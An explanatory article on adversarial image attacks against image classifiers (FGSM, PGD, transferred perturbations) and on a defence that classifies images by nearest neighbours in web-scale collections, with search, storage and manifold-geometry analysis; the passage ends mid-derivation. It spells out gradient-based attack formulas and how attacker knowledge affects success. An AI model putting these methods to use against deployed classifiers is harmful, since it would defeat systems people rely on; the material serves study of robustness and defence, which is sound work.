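# Classifying images by their nearest neighbours in web-scale collections as a defence against adversarial images

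## Adversarial images, transferred attacks and nearest-neighbour classification

An adversarial image is a photograph that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier mislabels it. The change is called an adversarial perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described the effect in deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In one demonstration, they altered photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, had labelled correctly, and AlexNet then labelled them all as ostriches.

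Most defences since then either train the classifier differently or try to clean the picture before classifying it. *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that instead looks up the most similar pictures in a collection of up to 50 billion web images and classifies those in place of the one it received. How well this works depends heavily on what the attacker knows and how they computed the perturbation.

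### How a classifier's own gradient yields an attack

ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in this field, has 1,000 classes. For each class, a neural network trained on it produces a raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$s_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier predicts the first class. The loss measures how badly that output fits the true class $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, $L(x,y) = -\log s_y$, where $s_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the true class. The loss here is 0.41 if the true class is the first and 2.41 if it is the third.

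Training a network involves computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. The same computation also gives the gradient with respect to the pixels, which an attacker uses to change the image so that the loss increases, keeping the weights fixed.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

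$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x,y)\right)$$

The sign function keeps the direction of each gradient entry and discards its size, so every pixel value moves up or down by $\epsilon$, whichever raises the loss.

Such a small change can have a large effect because an image contains so many pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values, three for each pixel. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each value by a weight of average magnitude 0.01 and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by about 15. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues had seen this difference on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still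 got 51% of them right, while adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

FGSM relies on the gradient at the starting image, and the gradient changes as the image moves. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore repeated the step with a smaller step length $\alpha$ and recomputed the gradient each time:

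$$x^{(m)} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x^{(m-1)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(m-1)},y)\right)\right\}, \qquad x^{(0)} = x$$

Clipping moves any pixel value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original, or outside the valid range, to the nearest allowed value. On an ImageNet classifier, FGSM halved accuracy even at the smallest $\epsilon$, then became little more effective until $\epsilon$ reached 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The iterated attack found finer perturbations, which were also more effective than FGSM's up to an $\epsilon$ of about 48.

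Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general form. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\right)\right)$$

where $S$ is the set of permitted changes and $\Pi$ replaces the image by the nearest permitted one. If the limit applies to each pixel value separately, $\Pi$ does the same as clipping, and what PGD adds in practice is a random starting point near the original image, with restarts from others. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better. That is a conjecture about attacks on one fixed, differentiable network, and a system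 that looks up neighbours in a collection is a different kind of target.

Dubey and colleagues use PGD with ten steps in their main experiments. They describe it as clipping the gradients, but in the update rule above the projection acts on the perturbed image. All the attacks described so far are untargeted. They increase the loss, and any wrong class counts as success, even if one breed of sled dog is classified as another. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for a wrong class that the attacker has chosen.

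### How large a perturbation is

To compare attacks, one needs a measure of how much the image changed. Dubey and colleagues divide the Euclidean length of the change by the Euclidean length of the original image:

$$\Delta(x,x^*) = \frac{\lVert x - x^* \rVert_2}{\lVert x \rVert_2}$$

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) used the same ratio, averaged over the test images. This relative perturbation size is 0.06 in the main tables of the 2019 paper.

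When a change is spread evenly over an image, the change per pixel value equals its relative size times the image's root-mean-square value. For the 224 by 224 colour image, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and a root-mean-square value of 0.5, a relative size of 0.06 changes each pixel value by 0.03, or roughly 8 steps on the scale of 255 that ordinary image files use. The image has length $0.5 \times \sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 194, so the whole change has length 11.6.

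An iterated attack by Guo and colleagues provides a check. With $\epsilon = 0.03$, its relative size was 0.075, which fits a root-mean-square value of 0.4 if the net change to each pixel value was about 0.03. The check is rough because their $\epsilon$ is the length of one step, and the steps can add up or cancel.

Changes of this size are small but well above the minimum needed to fool an undefended network. Kurakin and colleagues judged that people see changes of up to 16 steps out of 255 as slight noise, if they see them at all. The AlexNet perturbations of 2013 had an average distortion of 0.0065. If that figure is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, as in the same paper's MNIST experiments, their relative size on the example image would be about 0.013.

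Accuracy figures at "0.06" and at "8/255" are only approximately comparable. FGSM and PGD, as Dubey and colleagues describe them in their supplement, approximately limit the largest change to any one pixel value, while the reported size is the Euclidean length of the change divided by that of the image. A dark photograph has a shorter length, so the same change of 8/255 per pixel value gives a larger relative size, about 0.12 if the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

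### Why perturbations transfer between networks

All of these attacks need the gradient of some network, but the attacker may not have access to the target network. A perturbation computed on another network and applied to the target, called a transferred perturbation, often works too.

Early results showed that adversarial images made for one network sometimes fool another. Szegedy and colleagues computed perturbations for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units. These fooled that network on every image, and fooled a similar network with layers of 100 units on 20.3% of images. Perturbations computed for the smaller network fooled the larger one on 6.6%. Random noise with a greater standard deviation than the perturbations caused no errors in either network, so the size of the perturbations does not explain even the lower rate.

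Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer by the near-linear behaviour of neural networks. If the loss rises steadily along a direction, a perturbation only has to point roughly that way, and networks that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar directions. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s on different subsets of the data, which arrived at similar weights. If the linear explanation is right, different models should also agree on the wrong answer. When a deep network and a shallow linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, the linear classifier chose the deep network's wrong class 84.6% of the time.

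*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found that an image and its FGSM counterpart did not lie in the same region on which the network is exactly linear, and that the network was markedly less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. This weakens the claim that linearity causes adversarial images, but two networks could still share the directions in which they are vulnerable.

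In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer a reason why adversarial images made for one network often fool another. Photographs contain patterns, which the paper calls non-robust features, that predict the class well but that people cannot see and a small perturbation can reverse. A network trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps, so two networks trained separately are likely to learn the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses them fools both. To show that these features are informative, the researchers perturbed each training image until a standard network assigned it to some other class $t$, and then labelled the image $t$. The resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it classified unaltered test images with good accuracy, so it must have learned from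 the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial images may have other causes, and cite a construction that does not exploit such features.

If shared patterns explain transfer, it should weaken as networks differ more, and later work supports this. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared networks that arranged their internal features in more or less similar ways. Perturbations transferred 98% of the time where correlations in the data made the arrangements match closely, 33% where the match was partial and 5% where the data had no such correlations. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations from ordinarily trained networks tend to work only on their source network, though they can transfer strongly between closely related designs. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026),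 plain PGD transferred weakly between ordinary classifiers but better among adversarially trained ones, which are trained on adversarial images so that they resist them.

Attacks also lose strength when transferred to a resistant network. Mądry and colleagues trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 50.0% after a seven-step PGD attack on the network itself. Images made by attacking an independently trained copy reduced its accuracy to 64.2%, and images made by attacking a copy trained only on clean images reduced it to 86.0%.

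The transfer that matters for the web-scale defence is between two ordinary networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, a smaller and a larger version of the same design. Without any defence, the ResNet-50 of Dubey and colleagues classified 76.1% of clean ImageNet images correctly. Under PGD at a relative size of 0.06, its accuracy fell to 3.8% when the attacker used the ResNet-50 itself and to 4.6% when the attacker used the ResNet-18. For this pair, the transferred attack was almost as damaging as the direct one. An attack from a network less similar to the target would probably do less damage.

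### What the attacker knows

Experiments on nearest-neighbour defences repeatedly use three types of attacker. They differ in which network they have access to and whether they take the search into account.

| Attacker | Network used to compute the perturbation | Takes the search into account? | Name in the 2019 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-network | The classifier in use (ResNet-50) | No | Gray box |
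| Other-network | A different classifier (ResNet-18) | No | Black box |
| Full-knowledge | The classifier in use, with the features and the image collection | Yes | White box |

Dubey and colleagues use the term "gray box" in three ways in their 2019 paper. They first define a gray-box attacker as one with no direct access to the model but some information about its training data or its type. In their experiments, however, the attacker computes perturbations on the same ResNet-50 that classifies the images, and lacks only the defence. Guo and colleagues had already used the term in this sense, for an adversary who has the model's architecture and parameters but does not know that a defence is in place. Towards the end of the paper, Dubey and colleagues use the term for an adversary who knows about the defence but cannot obtain the exact image collection.

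A high accuracy in the "gray box" column means that the defence withstood perturbations aimed at the bare classifier with perfect knowledge of it. It does not measure how well the defence withstands an attacker who targets the search. The same-network attack is also a transferred attack, in the sense that its perturbation is computed from the classifier alone and then used against a system that combines the classifier with a search.

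"Black box" has more than one meaning too. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, use it for an attacker who can observe the target's outputs. Such an attacker could train a substitute network to imitate those outputs. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* notes that perturbations transfer better as the imitation improves. The other-network attacker in the 2019 nearest-neighbour paper does not imitate the target's outputs and instead uses a ResNet-18 trained on the same photographs.

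### Classifying by neighbours in feature space

Nearest-neighbour classification needs a way to measure how similar two images are. Comparing pixels directly works badly, because two photographs of the same dog can differ at almost every pixel if one is shifted slightly to the left. The usual solution is to compare feature vectors computed by a neural network. The network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers from the previous layer's output. The list from a chosen layer serves as the image's feature vector. In later layers, images with similar content tend to get nearby vectors.

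For most of their experiments, Dubey and colleagues use the output of a late layer of a ResNet-50, which for each image is a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. They average over the grid to get 2,048 numbers, then reduce these to a vector of 256 with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of numbers that vary most across images. The distance between two images is the Euclidean distance between their vectors.

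In its plain form, classification by K nearest neighbours finds the K stored images whose vectors lie closest to that of the new image and gives the new image their most common label. Imagine vectors of only two numbers, a new image at (1.0, 1.0) and five stored images:

| Stored image | Feature vector | Label | Distance from the new image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.1, 1.0) | dog | 0.10 |
| B | (0.8, 1.1) | cat | 0.22 |
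| C | (1.2, 0.7) | cat | 0.36 |
| D | (0.6, 0.5) | cat | 0.64 |
| E | (3.0, 0.2) | dog | 2.15 |

With K = 1 the answer is "dog", because the closest image is a dog. With K = 3 the neighbours are A, B and C, and "cat" wins by two votes to one. A larger K makes the result less dependent on one odd neighbour, but it also brings in less similar images.

A perturbation that moves the new image's vector a little, say to (1.1, 0.9), leaves the same three neighbours and the same answer, even if it changes the network's final output. A perturbation that moves the vector to (2.8, 0.3) makes E, C and A the nearest neighbours, and the vote goes to "dog". The defence therefore relies on perturbations not moving feature vectors far, which is not guaranteed. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that adversarial images undermine the use of distance between network features as a measure of visual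 similarity, since two images that look identical to a person can be far apart in the network's representation.

The web-scale defence computes a feature vector for each incoming image and retrieves the K stored images with the closest vectors (K = 50 in the main experiments). It then labels the incoming image by combining the classifier's predictions for those neighbours, without using a prediction for the incoming image itself.

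## How the defence classifies an image, step by step

Dubey and colleagues do most of the computation before they classify any new image. They run every image in the collection through a network once, storing a short feature vector in a search index and the classifier's softmax output in a lookup table. Classifying a new image then takes one pass through the network, one search and 50 lookups.

### Preparing the collection

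The features come from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The main experiments use the output of the fourteenth of its 16 blocks of layers, which the paper calls conv_5_1, just before the step that sets negative values to zero. Averaging this output over its 7 by 7 grid reduces it from 100,352 numbers to 2,048.

Principal component analysis reduces these to 256 by subtracting the average vector and multiplying the result by a fixed matrix. Dubey and colleagues computed that matrix from 3 million randomly selected images for the social-media and Flickr collections, and from the whole training set for ImageNet. Averaging first greatly reduces the computation this step needs. The standard method uses a table of how each input varies with every other, which has about 4 million entries for 2,048 inputs and about 10 billion for 100,352. Dubey and colleagues found that the averaging also improved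 accuracy.

They also tried three earlier layers, whose features change less under a perturbation but match images less well by content. These layers have finer grids, so a smaller grid remains after averaging. The earliest layer produces 256 numbers at each of 56 by 56 positions, and averaging leaves a 7 by 7 grid, or 12,544 numbers. The same kind of analysis then reduces these to 256, so vectors from every layer have the same length.

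To build the lookup table, the system runs the classifier on every image in the collection and stores the resulting 1,000 class probabilities under the image's identifier. The neighbours' labels are therefore the classifier's own predictions. If the classifier mistakes a stored photograph of a teapot for a vase, that photograph counts towards "vase" whenever the search returns it. Some collections contain only images with certain hashtags, but the hashtags are not used for labelling.

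None of these steps retrains a network, whereas an earlier retrieval-based defence by Jake Zhao and Kyunghyun Cho trains the feature network together with the weights that combine the neighbours. Because no retraining is needed, an operator can add the search to an existing classifier and later extend the collection by processing only the new images. Replacing the classifier takes more computation, since every entry in the table has to be recomputed. At an assumed 1,000 images per second, processing 50 billion images would take one GPU about 580 days.

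### Classifying a new image

Suppose an attacker has perturbed a photograph of a teapot so that the classifier labels it a vase. The system computes the photograph's feature vector in the same way as for the stored images, retrieves the K = 50 nearest neighbours and fetches their softmax outputs from the table. It then averages these outputs class by class:

$$\bar{s}_c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \, s_{i,c}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i}$$

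Here $s_{i,c}$ is the probability that the classifier assigned to class $c$ for neighbour $i$, and $w_i$ is that neighbour's weight. The weights can be equal, or larger for neighbours that the classifier labelled confidently. The system outputs the class with the highest average.

For example, the classifier might give 35 of the 50 neighbours 0.8 for "teapot" and 0.1 for "vase", and the other 15 neighbours 0.2 and 0.6. With equal weights, the averages are 0.62 for "teapot" and 0.25 for "vase", so the system answers "teapot".

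The system never uses the classifier's prediction for the incoming photograph, so the perturbation can raise the probability of "vase" to 0.99 without changing the answer, as long as the search returns the same neighbours. To change the answer, an attacker has to move the photograph's feature vector. That is possible because the first fourteen blocks of a ResNet-50 compute this vector from the perturbed photograph, and the classifier under attack is also a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

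Ignoring the image's own prediction lowers accuracy on images that nobody has tampered with. With the best collection and weighting in the 2019 paper, the system classified 68.1% of these images correctly, against 76.1% for the classifier alone. The system uses 50 neighbours because, in an experiment with collections of 100 million and 1 billion images, accuracy rose with the number of neighbours and levelled off at about 50.

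### Searching billions of vectors

An exact search would compare the new vector with every stored one. For 1 billion vectors of 256 numbers, that takes 256 billion multiplications per query, and the vectors fill about a terabyte of memory at four bytes per number. Dubey and colleagues use Faiss, an open-source library for approximate search, and the GPU methods described in *Billion-scale similarity search with GPUs* (Johnson, Douze and Jégou, 2017). These methods save time by examining only part of the collection and save memory by compressing the stored vectors.

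To divide up the collection, the library runs k-means clustering on a sample of the vectors. This yields a chosen number of centre points, and each stored vector joins the cell of its nearest centre. At query time, the search compares the new vector with the centres, picks the closest few cells and scans only the vectors in them. Douze, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *The Faiss library*, give the number of distance computations for $N$ stored vectors in $C$ equal cells, of which the search scans $P$:

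$$C + P \cdot \frac{N}{C}$$

The search computes the fewest distances when $C = \sqrt{PN}$. With $N$ = 1 billion vectors and $P$ = 64 scanned cells, the best $C$ is about 253,000 cells, and the search computes about 506,000 distances, roughly one for every 2,000 vectors in the collection. Johnson and colleagues used 262,144 cells for a set of that size. With 50 billion vectors and the same $P$, the minimum is about 3.6 million distances, so a collection 50 times larger requires about seven times as many distances.

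The formula is only a guide, because real cells differ in size and a finer partition usually means scanning more cells to maintain accuracy. Douze and colleagues also timed searches on sets of up to 1 billion vectors and found that search time grew roughly as $N$ to a power between 0.29 and 0.45, with higher powers for stricter accuracy targets. If that trend held beyond 1 billion, searching 50 billion vectors would take about three to six times as long as searching 1 billion.

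The index subtracts the centre of a vector's cell from the vector and compresses the remainder. Product quantisation cuts this remainder into short pieces and replaces each piece with the number of the most similar entry in a small codebook, which k-means has also learned. For example, a short remainder with the values (0.9, 0.1, −0.4, 0.5) can be cut into two pairs. If the closest entry in the first codebook is number 17, (1.0, 0.0), and the closest in the second is number 203, (−0.5, 0.5), the index stores just 17 and 203. With 256 entries per codebook, each number fits in one byte.

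For each query, the search tabulates the squared distances between the query's pieces and all the codebook entries. It then estimates the distance to any stored vector by adding up entries from this table. If the query's remainder in that cell is (0.5, 0.0, −0.5, 0.0), its estimated distance to the stored vector is 0.71, while the true distance is 0.66. Such errors can reorder neighbours that are almost equally close.

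Jégou, Tavenard and colleagues (2011), in *Searching in one billion vectors*, measured how often a search still finds the true nearest neighbour after the vectors are compressed. They used 1 billion vectors, each with 128 numbers describing a small patch of an image, and scanned all the compressed vectors for each query.

| Bytes per vector | True nearest neighbour ranked first | Among the first 10 | Among the first 100 |
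|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.5% | 27.4% | 58.6% |
| 16 | 24.5% | 67.1% | 95.2% |
| 32 | 48.7% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| 64 | 79.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 8 bytes per vector, the full scan took 5.6 seconds per query. When Jégou and colleagues divided the vectors into 8,192 cells and scanned only 64 of them, a query took 0.074 seconds. The true nearest neighbour also appeared among the first ten results more often, for 37.2% of queries, because the code only had to store each vector's offset from its cell's centre. This method needed about four more bytes per vector.

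The defence can probably tolerate such errors, because it needs 50 neighbours that mostly show the right kind of object. If the image shows a teapot, for example, the seventieth-closest teapot is about as useful as the fortieth. However, Dubey and colleagues do not compare exact with approximate search, so they do not measure the effect on accuracy.

Searching 1 billion images is fast enough that speed is not the main obstacle. Johnson and colleagues searched 1 billion image descriptors, each compressed to 20 bytes, in an average of 0.0133 milliseconds per query on four GPUs. They ran the queries in a batch of 10,000, and a single query would take longer. The search ranked the true nearest neighbour first for 45% of queries. Dubey and colleagues say a search takes milliseconds even with billions of images.

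The approach is still in use. *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (2026) describes a Faiss index of tumour images that uses the same combination of cells and one-byte codes. Faiss also offers indexes that link each vector to its neighbours and search by following the links towards the query. These must store the links as well as the vectors, and Douze and colleagues regard cell-based indexes as the only option when the uncompressed collection is too large to fit in memory.

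### Storage, and why the largest collection has different features

Dubey and colleagues wanted features that take less space for the 50 billion images, so they followed a method from *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues, 2018). Mahajan and colleagues had trained networks to predict hashtags on up to 3.5 billion Instagram images and built a search index of those images to find any that also appeared in their test sets.

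The recipe uses R-MAC (regional maximum activations of convolutions) instead of averaging over the grid. *Particular object retrieval with integral max-pooling of CNN activations* (2015) introduced R-MAC for finding pictures of the same object. The method covers the grid with rectangular regions and keeps the largest value of each of the 2,048 channels in each region. It then combines the regions into one vector of 2,048 numbers per image. Mahajan and colleagues reduced this vector to 512 numbers by principal component analysis and rounded each number to one byte for storage on disk.

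To build the index, they reduced the 512 numbers to 256 and split these into two halves, with 16,384 centres for each half. Each cell combines one centre from each half, so 32,768 centres give about 268 million cells. With 3.5 billion images, the average cell holds about 13, and each search covered the 256 cells nearest the query. A 32-byte code recorded each image's offset from the centre of its cell. With 50 billion images in the same partition, the average cell would hold about 186.

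These figures allow a rough estimate of storage, assuming 32-byte codes for both sizes of collection, an eight-byte identifier for each image and four bytes for each class probability. The identifiers take eight bytes because four-byte ones would run out at 4.3 billion images.

| What the system stores | Bytes per image | 1 billion images | 50 billion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 numbers, uncompressed | 1,024 | 1 TB | 51 TB |
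| 512 numbers, one byte each | 512 | 0.5 TB | 26 TB |
| 32-byte code and identifier | 40 | 40 GB | 2 TB |
| 1,000 class probabilities | 4,000 | 4 TB | 200 TB |

The compressed index for 1 billion images would fit in the memory of one server. For 50 billion images, it would fill the main memory of several servers, or more than 60 GPUs with 32 GB each, the top of the GPU memory range that Johnson and colleagues gave in 2017. The probabilities take up far more space than the index, but they can stay on disk because the system reads only 50 entries per query. Keeping only the largest few probabilities for each image would also greatly reduce the space they need.

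A much larger index built since then suggests that the estimate is realistic. Douze and colleagues describe one with 1.5 trillion vectors, each compressed to 54 bytes. It occupies 83 tebibytes, or about 61 bytes per vector, close to the combined size of a 54-byte code and an eight-byte identifier. A query takes roughly a second when spread across 20 servers.

The one-byte rounding and the short codes save space. Taking maxima over regions gives 2,048 numbers, the same as averaging, but changes which images count as similar. Mahajan and colleagues chose maxima because they make the vector less sensitive to cropping, which matters when looking for copies of a photograph. This may matter less when looking for other objects of the same class.

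### The image collections

Dubey and colleagues search four main collections.

| Collection | Images | How the images were selected |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50 billion | Public images from a social media site, chosen at random |
| Targeted | 1 billion | Images from the same site with at least one of 1,500 hashtags that match ImageNet classes |
| YFCC-100M | 100 million | A public set of Flickr images |
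| ImageNet training set | 1.28 million | The labelled photographs on which the classifier was trained |

They also use smaller versions of All and Targeted to study the effect of size. "Targeted" refers to how the images were chosen and is unrelated to targeted attacks.

The 1,500 hashtags were chosen using the procedure of Mahajan and colleagues. Each ImageNet class corresponds to a set of synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database of English. A hashtag qualifies if it matches one of these synonyms, either as written or with a space inserted, so "brownbear" matches "brown bear". There are more hashtags than classes because many classes have several names. Mahajan and colleagues found 940 million Instagram images with these hashtags in 2018, so a Targeted collection of 1 billion probably contained nearly all the images available.

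The two largest collections differ in size, in how the images were chosen and in the features that represent them, so comparing them cannot by itself show which of the three caused any difference in performance.

A web collection might also contain the test photographs. The search would then find an unperturbed copy of the attacked image, which would make the defence look better than it would be on new photographs. Mahajan and colleagues found copies of 150 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or 0.3%, among their 3.5 billion Instagram images. Overlap on that scale could raise accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. A collection fourteen times as large may contain more copies, and so may the Flickr set, since Mahajan and colleagues name Flickr among the sources that image datasets often share.

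### The test protocol

The attacker starts from an ImageNet photograph and runs the ten-step PGD attack against a network without any defence. The relative perturbation size is 0.06 in the main tables and ranges up to about 0.1 in the other experiments. Pixel values are then clipped to the valid range from 0 to 1. Dubey and colleagues took the attack code from Guo and colleagues, and chose PGD because recent competitions suggested it was the strongest attack available. Their supplement repeats several of the experiments with FGSM and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small change that makes a wrong class score higher than the right one.

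The same-network attacker uses the ResNet-50 that also produced the stored predictions, while the other-network attacker uses a ResNet-18 that is not part of the defence. Both attackers ignore the search, so no gradient passes through the choice of neighbours or the averaging of their predictions. The perturbed photograph then goes through the whole system, and the classification counts as correct only if the top class is the photograph's ImageNet label.

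## Whether adversarial images lie off the set of natural images

The defence classifies other photographs in place of the one it receives, which helps only if a search can undo the damage done by the perturbation. Dubey and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect that it can. Almost every possible array of pixel values looks like static, and natural photographs occupy only a thin set among them, the image manifold. Photographs of one teapot vary with camera position, lighting and a few other things, so they have far fewer degrees of freedom than the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image. Dubey and colleagues suppose that many adversarial perturbations move a photograph off the manifold, to an array that no physical process could have produced. Projection would undo such an attack by replacing the array with the nearest point of the manifold. Since nobody has a description of the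 manifold, the defence instead uses the nearest neighbours in a huge collection.

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Adversarial perturbations push an image off the image manifold.
2. A very large collection of photographs approximates the manifold.
3. The stored photographs nearest to a perturbed image show the same class of object as the original.
4. The classifier labels those stored photographs correctly.

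### Perturbations that leave the manifold

To measure how far adversarial images lie from the manifold, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset whose manifold is known. A program drew the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them at random, so the manifold consists of the images that the program can draw. The researchers perturbed test images with PGD, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then searched for the nearest image that the program could have drawn with the same letter and typeface. For almost all of the 4,377 adversarial images, this was the original test image. Their distance to the manifold therefore equalled the length of the perturbation, so the perturbation had left the manifold almost at a right angle.

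They repeated the test on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters whose manifold is unknown. They approximated the manifold around each test image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours, and the distance from the adversarial image to this space again matched the length of the perturbation.

These results support the premise, but a random perturbation would also lie mostly off the manifold. With the letter and typeface fixed, the program can vary an image in only six ways, while the image has 784 pixels, so on average less than 1% of a random perturbation's squared length would lie along the manifold. Being off the manifold therefore does not distinguish adversarial perturbations from random noise, which classifiers mostly tolerate. This is not an objection to the defence, because projection would remove both.

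It is less clear that the results extend to photographs. Stutz and colleagues point out that many background pixels in EMNIST are always black, so any change to them takes the image off the manifold. Photographs have no such pixels because camera noise slightly varies every pixel. The most complex images in the study were faces of 56 by 48 pixels, and the researchers had difficulty approximating the manifold for these at all.

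### Errors on the manifold itself

Projection cannot help if the classifier also makes mistakes on the manifold, close to images that it classifies correctly. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) reports such mistakes in an artificial task. The classifier had to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made these mistakes even though it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

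The researchers then ran PGD on the network, rescaling the point after each step to keep it on its original sphere. The attack found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points on the inner sphere, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Every misclassified point was still on the sphere that defined its class, so projecting it onto the manifold would not have moved it.

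Gilmer and colleagues also proved that no choice of model avoids this on the spheres unless its error rate is extremely small. If a model classifies a share $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, this gives 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for one error in a million. The reason is that most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator, so even a small region of errors is near most points.

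Real images need not behave like this. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the digits and lay 6.59 away from them on average. An ordinary network they trained misclassified only 0.7% of the digits, but its errors were just 1.3 away on average. The shape of the MNIST manifold does not force errors to be as close as they are in practice. Even on the spheres, the attack found no errors in fewer than 100 dimensions.

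Stutz and colleagues looked for on-manifold errors in handwriting and pictures of clothing. For each class they trained a generative network that turns a code of ten numbers into an image, and the attack changed the code instead of the pixels. It produced meaningful alterations, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar. These on-manifold adversarial images were much harder to find than ordinary ones, and the attack usually had to change more of the picture. They also became rarer as the classifier trained on more images, in line with its test error, whereas ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial images are test errors found by an attack.

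An attacker limited to small pixel changes will usually find it easier to leave the manifold of natural images, which favours the defence. In *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks against Adversarial Examples*, Zhao and Cho use retrieval against off-manifold images. They also defend separately against on-manifold images by training the classifier on random mixtures of neighbouring images, so that it behaves smoothly between them. Dubey and colleagues have no separate defence against on-manifold images.

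### Perturbations that carry real information

Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues complicate the idea that projection removes meaningless noise. They perturbed each training image towards another class and labelled it as that class. When they chose the new classes at random, a network trained on these images correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test images from CIFAR-10 and 87.9% from a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. Training on the original images gave 95.3% and 96.6%. A perturbation towards "cat" must therefore add patterns that photographs of cats contain.

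An image of a dog with such patterns added may still be off the manifold, since the combination might never occur in a photograph. But the patterns themselves are natural, and a network that has learned them will detect them in the perturbed image. This matters for a defence that uses such a network to decide which photographs are similar.

Some perturbations may work differently. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes images that exploit predictive but fragile patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights. If that distinction holds, those blind spots should have little effect on a search that uses another network's features, but fragile patterns that both networks use could mislead both.

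### Why a nearest neighbour can survive a perturbation

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives the strongest theoretical support for the premises about the collection and the neighbours' classes. Each stored image has a Voronoi cell, the region of points closer to that image than to any other stored image. If the stored images sample the manifold densely, these cells are long and thin and extend at right angles to the manifold. An image perturbed in that direction therefore tends to stay in the same cell and keep the same nearest neighbour.

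Suppose that all images of one class lie on a plane, and a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ moves one of them straight off it. By Pythagoras, this adds $\epsilon^2$ to its squared distance from every stored image on the plane, so their order by distance stays the same. Only stored images from another class can become the nearest, and only if the perturbation moves the perturbed image far enough towards them.

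Khoury and Hadfield-Menell turn this into a guarantee for curved manifolds. Each class has its own manifold, and the decision axis is the set of points equally far from the two nearest classes. Let $r$ be the shortest distance from any class to this axis, and let $\delta$ be the largest distance from a point of a manifold to the nearest stored image of its class. A perturbed image is then at most $\epsilon + \delta$ from a stored image of the right class and at least $2r - \epsilon$ from every stored image of a wrong one. The nearest neighbour has the right class if the first distance is smaller than the second, which gives the condition

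$$\delta < 2(r - \epsilon)$$

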